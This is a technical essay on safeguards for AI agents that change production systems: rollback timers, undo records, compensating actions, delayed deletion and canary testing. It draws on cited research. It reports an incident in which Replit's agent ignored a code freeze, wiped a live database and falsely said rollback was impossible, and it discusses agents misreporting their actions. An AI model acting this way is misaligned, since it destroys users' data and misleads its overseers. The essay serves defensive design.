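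People do forget to confirm a change. One engineer on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, compares the old and new configurations, commits with a five-minute timer, and sets a kitchen timer for three minutes. Without the kitchen timer, he writes, he will forget, and the router will reverse a good change. Little is lost if that happens, because the router keeps the configuration it has just reversed and can restore it with a short command, as DeLong (2022) points out in *junos config commit question*.

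That is a good reason to make reversal the default when nobody answers. A needless reversal usually wastes a few minutes, while a wrong change left in place can do much more harm. Juniper's management software follows this principle by default, using confirmed commits for every change to a device that supports them, according to Juniper Networks' *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*.

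### Why the timer must run outside the agent

An agent could write its own timer as a script that changes the DNS record, sleeps for ten minutes and changes it back. If somebody stops the agent, the script may stop too, leaving the wrong address in place. The change might also cut the connection the agent needs to reverse it. The router avoids these problems by keeping the timer and the old configuration itself.

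*NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) sets out the standard rules for provisional changes to network devices. If the connection that made the change ends for any reason, the device must return to its earlier configuration at once. It must also do so if it restarts before anyone has confirmed the change. This suits a person working in one long session, but it may not suit an agent whose tool opens a new connection for each command, because every change would be undone as soon as its command finished.

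For such cases, the standard lets a program attach a token to the change. The change then stays in place after the connection ends, and any session that presents the token can confirm it. A company can use this to separate the two roles by having a small program submit the agent's change, keep the token private, and confirm only when a health check passes. Juniper's management software already works somewhat like this. According to Juniper Networks' *confirmed commit from platform*, a program can answer "true" to confirm the change or "false" to roll it back.

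The agent should not confirm its own change. When an engineer confirms a change to a remote router, her reply is itself evidence that the change worked, because a bad one might have cut her off. But the checkout agent reaches the DNS provider by a route that doesn't depend on the shop's DNS record, so it could confirm the change while every customer was going to the wrong place. Juniper also lets a program postpone the reversal indefinitely by renewing the timer, so an agent that sticks to a wrong diagnosis could keep a bad change in place for hours. The company should limit renewals or prevent the agent from making them.

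Reversing a change can also erase other people's work. If the agent makes a provisional change at 2:00 and an engineer edits the same configuration at 2:05, the device may remove both edits at 2:10. Enns strongly suggests locking a shared configuration during the trial. For a single DNS record, the timer can instead check that the record still holds the address the agent wrote before restoring the old one.

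A timed reversal can also fail. Hershberger (2025), in *Try does not recover network*, investigated a report from a user who had removed an address, run "netplan try" and lost the connection. The connection should have come back after two minutes but did not. The tool had restored the old configuration files, but the network software had not detected them and kept using the new settings. According to Netplan's manual, users should check that a reversal has happened. A company should test its timer with a harmless change before relying on it, and should check the live service as well as the stored settings after each reversal.

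### Action B, step by step

The DNS standard has no built-in timer, so the checkout company has to supply one. It could be a small program with permission to change only this record. The table shows how the agent could use it, assuming clients keep each DNS answer for 300 seconds.

| Step | What happens if the agent stops afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Send test purchases through the old and the new load balancer | Nothing has changed |
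| 2. Lower the record's caching time from 300 to 30 seconds | Clients look the address up more often |
| 3. Wait 300 seconds | The same |
| 4. Have the timer program store the old address and start counting ten minutes | The timer finds the old address still in place and does nothing |
| 5. Change the address | The timer restores the old address, unless the health check has passed and confirmed the new one |
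| 6. Raise the caching time again, a day later | The new address stays, with the normal caching time |
| 7. Switch off the old load balancer | The change is complete, and going back now takes much longer |

Without steps 2 and 3, a wrong new address can misdirect some clients for up to 15 minutes. If no alarm goes off, the timer restores the old address after ten minutes, but a client that looked up the address just before then keeps the wrong one for another 300 seconds. In general, the worst case is the time until the reversal plus the caching time.

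With a caching time of 30 seconds, the worst case falls to ten and a half minutes. A health check shortens both cases if it finds the fault after two minutes and sets off the reversal at once:

| | Caching time 300 seconds | Caching time 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-minute timer, no earlier alarm | 15 minutes | 10 minutes 30 seconds |
| Health check triggers reversal after two minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |

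Waiting five minutes between lowering the caching time and changing the address lets the health check test the new load balancer under full load, because all clients then move to it within 30 seconds. Without the wait, clients could keep using old answers for up to 300 seconds. If the ages of those answers were evenly spread, only about two-fifths of the clients would have moved after two minutes, and the check would be testing the new load balancer under partial load. Lowering the caching time in the same edit as the address would shorten the reversal just as much, but lowering it first is also a nearly harmless test of whether the agent's credentials and tools can edit the record.

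If the new address is right, waiting during an incident means that the average client reaches the working load balancer a little under three minutes later. A company can avoid this delay by permanently keeping a short caching time on any record that an agent may change, but the University of Wisconsin notes in its staff guide that this puts more load on the servers that answer DNS queries.

*Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), the standard that describes DNS, advises lowering the caching time before an expected change and raising it again afterwards. *A compromise policy*, an AfNOG training slide for network operators, suggests a normal caching time of one or two days, cut to ten minutes one or two days before the change. An agent repairing a checkout at night can't wait that long, so somebody has to shorten long caching times well before any incident.

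These figures also assume that resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for clients, stop using answers when they expire. According to *Changes to Time-to-Live (TTL) values in reverse DNS zones*, a post on a mailing list of RIPE, the European network operators' group, a resolver that can't refresh an expired answer may keep serving it. A few clients could therefore see the wrong address for longer than the table shows.

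### Faults that appear after the timer has ended

Suppose the new load balancer has a memory leak that gradually uses up its 3,000 megabytes of free memory over six hours. It loses 500 megabytes an hour, or about 83 in ten minutes, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The health check passes, the program confirms the change, and the service fails hours later.

A longer timer doesn't help much. Juniper's routers accept a timer of more than four billion seconds, or about 136 years, but even a six-hour timer either locks the configuration for six hours or risks undoing changes other people make in the meantime.

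It makes more sense to confirm after ten minutes but keep rollback possible for longer. In the plan for Action B, the old load balancer stays on and the caching time stays at 30 seconds for a full day, including the busy hours. A check after an hour would find 500 megabytes missing, and if the trend continued, someone could restore the old address hours before the failure. Bilal and colleagues list an observation period after each change among the duties of an agent with limited power to act. Somebody other than the agent has to be responsible for that period, because the agent's task will probably end long before it does.

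### Faults that the health check doesn't measure

The check can also miss a fault that appears immediately. The new load balancer might serve the checkout page correctly but drop the card-payment provider's messages confirming that customers have paid. Response times would look normal while paid orders stayed marked as unpaid. Cloudflare's zero bot scores were similar, because no error appeared where engineers would normally look.

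Bilal and colleagues warn that different failures can produce nearly the same pattern in the measurements. Traces, which record the path of individual requests, give more detail, but systems usually keep only a sample of them, and they may not cover every component. The most useful check for Action B would count completed and paid orders, since that is what the service is for. The company could also make a test purchase every minute and follow it through to confirmation. Even so, the timer will confirm a harmful change if the check doesn't cover that kind of harm.

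### When reversal does more harm than the fault

Restoring the old load balancer is fairly safe because a load balancer holds no orders. If the agent had instead pointed the service at a different database, a shop taking one order a second would have stored 600 orders there by the end of the ten minutes. A reversal would leave those orders in a database that the service no longer reads. Bilal and colleagues similarly distinguish moving traffic between front-end servers that hold no data, which is generally low-risk, from changing which copy of a database is in charge, which can lose records or put them out of sequence. For database changes like these, an alarm and a halt to new orders may be better than an automatic reversal.

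During an incident, rolling back may restore the fault. If the agent has repaired the service but the checking program crashes before confirming the repair, the timer sends customers back to the broken load balancer. If half of the checkouts were succeeding before the change, going back still protects that half, since the new address might serve nobody, but it gains nothing if all of them were failing.

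When a timer runs out, a device can switch to a configuration the user has chosen instead of restoring the previous state. *Confirmed commit with user specified automatic rollback configuration* (Subbaiah, 2024), a patent granted to Juniper, describes this method. The checkout company could use it to send customers to a page that asks them to come back later, which is better than a checkout that takes their card details and fails.

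### When the incident confuses the comparison

The health check for Action B is a before-and-after comparison, and an incident makes such comparisons even less reliable. Suppose half of all requests are failing when the agent changes the address, and two minutes later only a tenth are. The new load balancer may have solved the problem, but the payment provider may have recovered by itself, or customers may have given up, leaving fewer requests to compete for the same servers. The check may also reverse a change that was helping if the incident gets worse for an unrelated reason.

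Bilal and colleagues recommend running at least one test that could disprove the agent's explanation before making any change with a large blast radius. Step 1 of the plan for Action B is an easy test of this kind because both load balancers are running. If test purchases made at the same time succeed through the new one and fail through the old one, the old one is probably at fault. If they fail through both, the cause is elsewhere, and the agent should leave the DNS record alone.

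The agent would draw the wrong conclusion from a test purchase if the old load balancer were failing only because it had too much traffic. The new load balancer has no customers yet, so the purchase would succeed, but the new one might fail in the same way once all the customers arrived. The agent would learn this only after changing the address, so it still needs the two-minute check and the timer even when the test succeeds.

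## Undoing changes without a rollback plan written in advance

The timer for Action B can restore the old DNS address because the company decided beforehand how to undo that change. Nobody can write a rollback plan for a change the agent hasn't come up with yet, such as a combination of editing a firewall rule, adding two servers and emptying a queue.

However, the agent builds its changes from a limited set of operations, so people can prepare an undo for each one. This moves responsibility for rollback from the person who plans a change to the people who provide the tools. Before a tool changes anything, it must record the prior state or specify a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action that can't be reversed exactly. A refund, for example, compensates for a payment. The rollback plan for an improvised change is then the list of these records, which grows as the agent works.

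### What each tool has to record

At the checkout company, the rules for some common operations might look like this:

| Operation | What the tool saves first | How to undo it | What stays changed or lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set a server's connection limit | The old limit | Write the old limit back | Purchases that failed in the meantime |
| Change the DNS record | The old address and caching time | Write both back | Some clients use the new address until their stored answer expires |
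| Add a server | The new server's identifier | Remove that server | Anything stored only on that server |
| Restart a server | Its settings | Nothing can undo it | Half-finished purchases in its memory |
| Email a customer | The text and the recipient | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
| Delete a storage volume | Nothing that would be enough | Nothing can undo it | The data |

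Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a prior state exactly:

- a complete record of that state exists, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand;
- whoever has to undo the change can already write the state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Grigorev's course platform failed the second condition, because only AWS's staff could see the surviving snapshot. Almost any change to a live checkout fails the third, because customers act on it within seconds. Restoring the old connection limit doesn't recover the lost sales.

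It is hard to judge in advance how fully an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call, on a five-step scale that ends at irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. The new ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Part of the disagreement was about whether an action that also sends a notification can count as reversible. Testing also showed that the documented way to undo a commit in Git did not restore the record of a merge in progress. A company should therefore try each undo on a copy, compare the result with the starting state, and treat the operation as irreversible until it has done so. Waghmare and Sufi treat calls that their system doesn't recognise the same way.

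The records needed to undo changes have to be kept outside the agent, because an agent can be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent when it ignored a declared freeze and wiped a live database. Fortune reported that month that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it restored the data.

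The agent may have known nothing about Replit's backups and simply produced a plausible answer. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started to re-enter the data by hand, which would have made a later restoration messier. A list of restore points from the platform would have answered the question without involving the agent. (Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the platform would separate development databases from production ones.)

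### Memory, unfinished work and outside effects

Vendors and researchers use "rollback" for quite different things. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, distinguish between:

- correcting what the agent has stored, such as a note that the old load balancer is faulty;
- reversing the finished steps of a half-finished task, such as removing two servers after the request for a third has failed;
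- undoing an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment.

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 27 offer any rollback. That count combines all three meanings of rollback, and they think it almost certainly overstates how many systems can undo outside effects.

Correcting an agent's memory is easier than undoing its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always cut an agent's context (the text the model works from) back to an earlier point, but whether anyone can reverse the agent's effects on the world depends on the actions it took. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a more careful method that traces which conclusions and actions relied on a wrong memory and reworks only those, but it cannot undo an irreversible effect outside the agent.

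Correcting the memory alone can even make things worse. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves the agent's context and its working files together at each step. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier step and take along a summary of what went wrong. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and then removed one part at a time:

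| What the agent can do when it gets stuck | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Only carry on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Rewind context and files, and keep a summary | 87.8% |
| Rewind files but not context | 65.9% |
| Rewind context and files, but keep no summary | 51.2% |
| Rewind context but not files | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound its context but not its files did worse than one that couldn't rewind, presumably because its context no longer matched the files. The same mismatch occurs when an engineer restarts a confused operations agent with an empty context but leaves its half-made changes in place. Somebody should undo those changes first or give the new agent a list of them.

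The choice of restore point mattered in one task, where an agent had to repair a software library and then produce a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. Starting again from the beginning restored the files but discarded the good repairs, and all 26 new attempts failed. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the mistake and finished the task.

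AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues say that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. It would help while the checkout agent is editing a configuration file, but not after the agent has sent a command to the cloud provider. In the tests, a program also told the agent after each submission which requirement it had failed first, and feedback from a failing checkout service is rarely that clear.

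### Compensating actions

Database researchers faced the problem of half-finished work long before AI agents existed. A database transaction is a group of operations that the database either completes or cancels as a whole. While it runs, others may have to wait for the records it is using, which is a problem if it takes hours. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed breaking such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions finish or compensating transactions amend what the finished ones did.

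An online shop might reserve a pair of shoes, charge the customer's card and then find that no courier is available. It would compensate by refunding the card and releasing the shoes. The customer will still see a charge and a refund on the statement, and another shopper may have gone elsewhere because the last pair seemed to be sold.

The designer of a saga knows its steps in advance, but an agent's steps emerge only as it works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) handles this by pairing actions in advance with the ones that undo them, such as "book a flight" with "cancel a flight", and leaving the sequence open. A program between the agent and its tools logs each call with its inputs and results. When a call fails, the program retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through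 the log, last call first, and runs the compensating action for each, taking details such as the booking reference from the logged results. It then tells the agent what it has undone.

The test that bears most on improvised changes used three problems in which something fails that the instructions never mention. In one of them, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Each system tried each problem three times, with two different models:

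| System | Successful runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions to recover from failures | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM, which plans the task and its compensations first | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

With Gemini, RAC was clearly ahead. With GPT-5.4, an ordinary agent with good instructions did as well as RAC, which failed all three runs of the group booking. Nine runs are too few to support firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. Still, SagaLLM struggled as one would expect of a system whose recovery plans were written for foreseen failures. In an extra test without limits, it used ten rounds of replanning and about five million tokens, the word fragments that models process, before it gave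 up.

The main reason to log an agent's actions outside the agent is that the log survives if the agent crashes and is still correct when the agent gives a false account of what it did.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. A company should not copy this default, because after Action C a rollback would skip the deleted volume. For infrastructure, an agent should not be allowed to use a tool until someone has specified how to undo its effects.

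### Undo for the people who run systems

Compensation works one action at a time. In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Brown and Patterson tried to give the person who runs a whole service an undo command. They built it for an email server, in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system returns the server's storage to a moment before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes whatever went wrong, for instance a filter that was throwing away real messages.
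3. **Replay.** The system carries out again everything that users and incoming mail have done since that moment, now on the repaired server.

Brown and Patterson placed a program between users and the mail server to record requests such as "deliver this message" or "move it to that folder", so that they could be replayed after an undo. Without the replay, the undo would destroy every message that had arrived since the mistake. A replay can contradict what people have already seen, because a user may have read a message that a repaired filter now removes. Their system could only explain such differences to the user.

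The checkout company could use the same approach for its database. If an agent corrupts the orders table at 2:00 and someone notices at 3:00, restoring the 2:00 copy would lose an hour of orders. If the company also kept a log of incoming orders outside that database, it could replay them after the restore. The replay would have to skip the card payments, or customers would pay twice.

Chen, Pan and colleagues build on that idea of a system-wide undo in a system for agents that repair cloud services, described in *STRATUS* (2025). Different agents detect a fault, diagnose it and repair it, and the ones that detect and diagnose can only read. A score decides whether a repair stays:

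μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here μ(s) is the severity of system state s, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each number contributes. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, four alerts, one broken commitment and three unhealthy machines give a severity of 4 + 2 + 9 = 15. A complete crash has infinite severity.

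The repair agent then works in transactions:

1. Checkpoint: it records the state of the system.
2. Execute: it runs its commands one after another, at most 20 of them.
3. Commit or abort: the system computes the severity again. If the service has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them all.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with updates to a service's image, the packaged program that each copy of the service runs. The agent stops every copy, installs the new image and starts three copies again:

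| | Faulty image | Good image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity before | 15 | 15 |
| Severity partway through | 24 | 22 |
| Severity at the end | 30 | 11 |
| Decision | Undo | Keep |
| Severity afterwards | 15 | 11 |

The severity rises partway through in both cases because the agent has stopped the service. A rule that undid the change at the first sign of worsening would therefore have rejected the good image too, so the system evaluates the change only at the end.

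STRATUS reverses its changes using a stack of undo records, each containing the object that the agent changed and its earlier state. The undo agent applies the newest record first, which matters when an agent changes one setting twice. If an agent raises a limit from 20 to 30 and then lowers it to 24, the records contain 20 and 30. Applying the newest record first sets the limit to 30 and then to 20, its original value. Applying the oldest first would leave it at 30.

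The agent may only take actions that can be undone. Its tools block irreversible actions or convert them into recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Read literally, this rule would also forbid restarts, because what a program held in memory can't be recovered. STRATUS evidently treats a fresh copy with the same settings as good enough, since restarts are among its most common repairs.

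It follows that after any transaction, the severity is never higher than when the incident began. A kept change can't raise it, undoing a change returns it to its earlier value, and reading doesn't affect it. But the proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else is changing the system. Chen and colleagues concede that undoing every change perfectly is still difficult in practice, especially where an application keeps its own data or deals with outside parties.

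They tested three versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents work on a running cloud system with a deliberate fault:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo before each retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

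Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its previous failed attempt. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs leave the system harder to fix, but their sample is small. Solving 9 of 13 problems is compatible with a true success rate of about 42 to 87 per cent, and solving 3 with about 8 to 50 per cent. GPT-4o is also outdated, and a newer model would probably need fewer attempts. The benefit of undo could therefore be smaller, though AgentRewind's results with GPT-5.4 suggest it would not disappear.

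On a second benchmark, ITBench, the system solved 9 of 18 problems, partly because the planted fault in eight problems disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs. A wrong setting in a real system would still be wrong after a restart.

### What the STRATUS guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers severity before and after a transaction. Customers also experience the time in between, when the faulty image took the severity to 30. If each command takes 15 seconds, a transaction of 20 commands can leave them with a worse service for five minutes before anyone or anything judges the result, and the undo takes more time. STRATUS may retry up to nine times, and it retried at least five times on over 30 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems. During an incident in which half the checkouts still work, a company might prefer a limit of three commands, or a rule that aborts when severity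 passes some ceiling. With a ceiling of 25, the faulty image would have triggered the undo at 30, and the good one, which peaked at 22, would have passed. (In this example the ceiling would save no time, because 30 was also the final value.)

STRATUS uses a lock to let only one of its agents change the system at a time, but the lock doesn't stop changes by an engineer or by a program that adds servers when traffic rises. Undoing the agent's changes can then erase theirs too, as a reversal timer can. If the engineer's work lowered the severity, STRATUS keeps an agent's repair that didn't help.

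The system also measures severity immediately after the last command, so it would miss the new load balancer's slow memory leak. It would also commit Action C, if a tool allowed it, because deleting a volume that nobody needs until the end of the month leaves alerts, commitments and machines unchanged. An unchanged score is enough to commit, so changes that achieve nothing can pile up overnight. The checkout company should therefore keep the undo records for days after a commit, as it keeps the old load balancer running after Action B.

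### When other people have built on the change

Old undo records are dangerous, though, because using them can erase work that others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file that an agent had edited and a colleague had then added a paragraph to. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit returned the file exactly to its starting state, but also deleted the colleague's paragraph. A merge that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits overlapped, the merge did not choose between them. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it later, and the database then looked as if nothing had happened.

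The later work may be in another system, where comparing files would not find it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that finds a free meeting time, sends out the invitations, and then learns that it had read an outdated calendar. The software can rerun the search without error, but the invitations still show the old time. The equivalent for the checkout agent would be removing a load balancer it had created at 2:00 after an engineer had pointed the DNS record at that load balancer at 2:30.

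DART allows a partial rollback only if no later, finished step has used the result of the step being undone, and if the rollback doesn't go back past any effect that people have marked as irreversible. Otherwise it blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task. In a safety audit of 47 attempted recoveries, it allowed 35 and blocked 12. The audit found no unsafe rollbacks and no needless blocks, but with only 35 allowed rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8 per cent. Partial rollbacks saved a lot of work where DART allowed them. In one form-filling test, the agent repeated one step instead of 29.

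DART is limited for infrastructure work because it responds only to failures that a tool reports, such as errors and timeouts, and people must review in advance the points where a task can resume. Yang and colleagues also describe rerunning the whole task as always safe, which is doubtful for a repair because a second run without idempotency tokens could add the same servers twice.

Applying a rule like DART's across a company requires knowing which tasks used which resources. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording a footprint for every agent task, meaning everything it reads and writes, including files, databases and outside services. If a task has to be undone, the software reverses its writes and then the work of any task that had read them, while unrelated tasks continue. To undo a change, the software restores a saved version if the system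 keeps versions, and otherwise runs a compensating action.

The undo is a proposal that nobody has yet tested. The experiments measured a related problem, in which coding agents working in parallel overwrite each other's files or rely on something that another agent has removed. In one task, running the agents in parallel saved about 40 per cent of the time but introduced errors. Once the plan accounted for dependencies between agents, the work succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the steps in sequence.

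Much of the scheme depends on the outside services. Mraz and colleagues want providers to accept a task's identifier with each request, to be able to reverse everything done under it, and to treat each change as tentative until someone confirms it. The last of these would amount to a reversal timer in every service. Until providers offer this, the checkout company can do an easy part of it. Its tools can attach the incident's number to each object the agent creates or changes, and refuse to undo a change if anyone else has changed the object since.

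### Backups that are slow to use

A company with good backups can still need weeks to undo a mistake if the backups cover more than the mistake did. In April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, tried to remove an old app from some customers' sites. According to its own review, one team gave another the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs, and the deletion script accepted either. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get their data back.

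Atlassian could have restored its entire data store to a point before the deletion, but that would have erased the later work of every customer whose site was still running. It had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites alongside the live ones. Its engineers first created new sites and replaced the old identifiers wherever other systems used them, which took about 48 hours per group of sites. Reusing the old identifiers later cut this to about 12 hours.

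A company that lets agents work on shared systems should rehearse restoring a small part, such as one table or one customer's records, into a database that is still in use, and time the exercise. Grigorev's nightly test checks that his whole database can be restored, which is an easier task. PocketOS had a different problem, because its founder could not see the backups that turned out to exist.

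Atlassian's script had a mode that would have marked the sites for deletion but left them recoverable. Someone ran it in the mode meant for data that the company has to destroy permanently.

### Deleting a volume without destroying it

The milder mode is a form of delayed deletion, which makes something unavailable immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Some cloud services already work this way. AWS, for example, waits 7 to 30 days before destroying an encryption key. Delayed deletion is the best available answer to Action C, because banning volume deletion would leave the company paying for every unused disk indefinitely.

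The company would take the delete command away from the agent and give it a tool that works like this:

1. The agent asks to delete the volume, and the tool records its name, its labels and the servers that have used it.
2. The tool stops every server from attaching the volume, and tells the team that owns it when the destruction will happen.
3. If a job needs the volume, the job fails. The resulting alert names the volume and explains how to release it.
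4. At the end of the waiting period, a separate program checks that nobody has tried to use the volume, and destroys it.

The block in step 2 matters as much as the wait. If the volume stayed available, the month-end job would run as usual, the owners would hear nothing, and the program would destroy the data a few days later. If the volume is blocked, the job fails once, which shows that someone needs the volume while the data still exists. A canary could not provide that warning for Action C.

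A 30-day wait before permanent deletion can be too short to protect data used by a monthly job. Suppose the job runs at 23:00 on the last day of each month, and the agent deletes the volume at 2:00 on 1 January. The wait ends at 2:00 on 31 January, 21 hours before the job next runs. With a 35-day wait, the job would still fail on 31 January, but the owners would have about four days to restore the volume. A yearly job would need a wait of more than a year.

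Keeping a volume that looks unused costs little. AWS has long listed its general-purpose volumes at $0.08 per gigabyte per month in its Virginia region, so a 500 GB volume costs $40 for 30 days, or about $47 for 35 days. Even if only one in a hundred supposedly unused volumes turns out to matter, the company pays about $4,700 for each one it saves, which is probably less than it would cost to reconstruct a month of accounts. Prices vary by region and provider, so a company should use its own in this calculation. Moving the data to a snapshot is cheaper, at a list price of about $0.05 per gigabyte per month, but then someone has to restore the snapshot before the failed job can run.

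The agent must not be able to shorten the wait or run the program that destroys the volume. The tool should also report clearly what it did, with a reply such as "blocked now, destruction on 5 February". Otherwise, an agent that still sees the volume in the provider's list may conclude that the deletion failed and look for another way to delete it.

Delaying deletion isn't always practical. A company that must erase a customer's personal data by a legal deadline has to count the waiting period towards that deadline or have a person approve immediate destruction, which was the purpose of Atlassian's other mode. Delay also doesn't help an agent that needs to free space on a full disk, because the files still take up space while they wait to be deleted. The agent can move them to another volume, as STRATUS does, but moving 400 GB at 125 megabytes a second takes about 53 minutes. If the full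 disk has taken the checkout down, enlarging the disk is usually quicker, and nothing has to be deleted right away.

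## Testing the agent when its individual changes cannot be tested

Undo records and waiting periods reduce the harm from a bad change, but a company that gives an agent access also needs to know how often the agent will make one. It can learn this by testing the agent, though not by testing the changes in advance, because most of them don't exist yet. Although the checkout agent may make a particular repair only once, the same version of the agent will make hundreds of repairs. The company can try a new version on part of the work, compare it with the old one, and withdraw it if it does worse.

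This only works if the agent's version stays fixed. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* tells teams to keep a history of the agent's prompts, its tool permissions and the limits on what it may decide, and warns them not to treat a new prompt as low-risk just because no code has changed. The record should include the model too, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging proposed changes to agents, warns that old logs no longer represent the agent after such an unannounced update.

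### From old incidents to live ones

Operators usually widen an agent's authority in stages. Bilal and colleagues define the authority at stage k as

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k)

where T_k^read is the set of tools with which the agent can look things up, T_k^write the set with which it can change something, and G_k the set of checks it can't bypass. For the checkout agent, the stages could be:

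| Stage | What the agent does | What the company can learn | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | Works on data from past incidents | Whether it finds the cause that engineers found | What its own repair would have led to |
| Proposals only | Works on live incidents, while engineers make the changes | How often its repair matches the engineers' | How it reacts when its own repair fails |
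| Low-risk targets | Changes things that have copies and are easy to reset | How well it carries out and checks a change | How it handles the database or the DNS record |
| Wider permission | Changes the live service within fixed limits | How often its changes really fail | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

Recorded data is limited as a test because it doesn't respond to what the agent does. *SREGym* recommends live environments because a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. A company can make its tests more realistic by recreating an old fault on a copy of its service, for example by restoring the wrong setting that caused it.

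An engineer should decide what to do before she sees the agent's suggestion, because people accept most of what an agent proposes.

It makes sense to widen permission for one type of change at a time. Two months of successful server restarts are a reason to let the agent restart more servers, but hardly a reason to let it edit a permissions policy. Published tests of agents that make changes are still scarce, so a company has to rely mostly on its own tests in the upper stages.

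Those tests need incidents that the developers haven't already used. If a team adjusts the agent's prompt until it solves twenty old incidents, a perfect score on those twenty proves little. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires developers to freeze a version before anyone draws its test cases, and to use fresh cases for any version they change in response to the results. Its statistical method has been tested only in simulation, without a real agent, but the rule is easy to follow.

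### A canary for a new version

AWS's guidance recommends starting a new version at 5 to 10 per cent of traffic, measuring each version separately, and testing whether any difference is statistically significant before going further. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* adds an earlier gate, where the pipeline blocks a version that completes too few tasks or too often invents facts or picks the wrong tools. It suggests setting the thresholds at the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves.

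Such a canary works well for an agent that answers thousands of customers a day, but an infrastructure agent does far less. If the checkout agent makes 50 changes a day, a new version given a tenth of the work makes five. Suppose 1 per cent of the old version's changes cause a failure and 2 per cent of the new version's do. After twenty days and 100 changes, the expected count is two failures from the new version against one from the old, and chance could easily reverse that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the new version would have to make roughly 1,300 changes, which would take more than eight months.

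Failures are too rare for the company to compare versions of the agent quickly, so it can also count more frequent events, such as changes that engineers reverse or requests that an automated check blocks. These counts give earlier warning of a careless version, but they miss one that is careless only with storage volumes.

The company should randomly assign each incident to one version of the agent. If engineers choose, they will probably give the new version the easier incidents. Splitting an incident between versions would also distort the comparison, because each change depends on what the previous one did.

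Small declines can add up if a company compares each version of the agent only with the previous one. If it accepts any version whose success rate is at most half a percentage point lower, the rate could fall five points over ten releases without anyone seeing a significant drop. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* avoids this by comparing new versions with a fixed reference version on the abilities that the company wants to protect.

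If the canary fails, AWS recommends going back to a version the team has marked as known to be good. The version just before the canary may be only an hour old. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for the switch, whether a person or an alarm starts it, and tells teams to rehearse it every quarter.

However, withdrawing a version affects only later decisions. The connection limits and DNS addresses it set remain in place, and its deletions are not undone. If the company withdraws it after twenty days, engineers may have 100 changes to review, some of which other people have since built on. They need a record of which version made each change, and the old version needs information about any repair that the new one left half finished. Five minutes is also much longer than the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its production volume.

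### What a clean record shows

Suppose the new version makes n changes and none of them fails. If its true failure rate is p, and the changes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

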